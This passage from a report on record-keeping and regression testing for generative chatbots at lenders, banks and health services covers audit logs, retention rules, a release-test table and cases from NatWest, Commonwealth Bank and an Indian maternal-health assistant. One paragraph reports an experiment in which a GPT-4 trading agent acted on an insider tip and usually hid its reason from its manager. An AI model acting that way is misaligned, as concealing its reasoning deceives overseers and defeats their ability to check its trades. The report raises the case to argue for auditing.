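- the customer's message, the confirmed question and the payment date
- the account facts, the calculator's version and its result
- the template's version and the retrieved passages
- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the text the customer received, with any edits by staff and the name of whoever approved it

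The calculator is ordinary software, so the lender can archive it and rerun it years later, but the lender can only read the explanation.

Ren and colleagues found that none of the trading studies they reviewed recorded all five elements needed to reconstruct a decision: the inputs with their times, the stated reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The closest studies recorded three. Stated reasoning was recorded most often, but it is the weakest evidence. In one experiment they describe, a GPT-4 trading agent acted on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. A bank should therefore keep the model's explanation but check it against the other records.

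Firms also have to preserve their logs. American brokers that keep electronic records must use storage that can't be overwritten, or an audit trail that can recreate anything altered or deleted. The EU AI Act requires firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Ren and colleagues note that neither rule makes clear whether a model's instructions, retrieved passages and reasoning count as records, but a lender that may face a complaint in 2028 has good reason to keep them anyway.

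### Tests before each change

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The firm runs the same cases through the old and new versions and compares the results part by part:

| Part | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Early repayment charge | Recalculate stored cases | Every figure matches, unless the rule itself changed |
| Warnings and emergency messages | Compare with the approved text | Identical, character for character |
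| Triage level | Urgent cases in many phrasings, several runs each | No emergency that the old version caught and the new one misses |
| Explanation | Compare facts in the old and new replies | No rise in wrong facts, and a person has read the replies that changed |
| Scope | Proper, off-topic and disguised questions | Neither wrongful refusals nor wrongful answers increase |

A change to one part can affect another, so the firm should run the whole table even when it has edited only one document. For triage, it also needs a baseline from two runs of the old version.

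NatWest's researchers replay past conversations through new versions of a model to decide whether to replace the old one. This works well for a customer's opening message, but later messages were replies to the old chatbot and may make no sense if the new one has asked something different. Simulated customers avoid this problem because they can respond to whatever the new version writes.

An automated judge can score the replies, but it needs checking too. An early judge in the Indian project agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down honest replies of "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated India's guidelines as mistakes. Agreement improved once the judge could see the retrieved passages. If a firm changes its judge and its chatbot in the same week, it can't tell which change affected the scores.

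Tests before release won't include everything customers will write, so the Indian team also reviews live conversations every week for missed emergencies, needless alarms and technical faults. New failures found in that review can be added to the next regression test.

### Services that moved from scripts to generation

NatWest has moved its customer chatbot, Cora, from scripted answers towards generated ones. According to NatWest Group, a customer who asked about a mortgage used to get a link. The new version answers more conversationally and adds links to the details. At the launch, NatWest Group described it as a 12-week pilot covering only certain kinds of enquiry.

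In March 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported the bank's statement that generative AI had helped improve customer satisfaction by 150% and reduce handovers to staff. IBM, which built the system with the bank, puts the improvement at about 150% "for some answers". If satisfaction means the share of customers who were satisfied, it can rise by 150% only from 40% or lower. The improvement may therefore come mostly from questions that the scripts handled badly. Neither statement includes an error rate.

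Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, is the closest case to a reversal. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the cuts the next month and told Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary. According to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but it then conceded that calls had risen, and managers were relying on overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The reversal applied to staffing, not to the bot. The bank had counted on fewer handovers before measuring them for long enough.

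In health, the best evidence comes from the Indian assistant, because the team randomly assigned users to the new system or the older one, which matched questions to set intents. Over 14 days, the roughly 15,000 users in each group averaged 1.14 messages with the new system and 0.73 with the old. Almost the same share wrote at all (21.4% and 20.2%), so the difference came from people who kept writing. Messages with personal details, such as the stage of pregnancy, which an assistant needs to adapt its answers, rose by 74%. But people may also write more because the first reply didn't help, and Jha and colleagues say that greater use isn't evidence of better health.

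Mental health apps have moved the same way. Woebot, whose trial compared scripted and generated replies, closed its app in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* links the closure to regulatory uncertainty and a growing preference for generative systems. Wysa, a rival that began as a rule-based app, now uses generative AI inside what it calls a "deterministic framework". One reason to keep the framework, according to the same article, is that widely used language models in one study responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst on delusions.

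Hospitals' surgical chatbots are mostly hybrids already. The review *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Surgical Care* found that they identified symptoms with 98.5% accuracy but answered patients' questions appropriately only 79.0% of the time. They also saved staff between 9 and 39 hours per 100 patients. A hospital could spend some of those hours reviewing the chatbot's answers, since it is worse at answering questions than at identifying symptoms.
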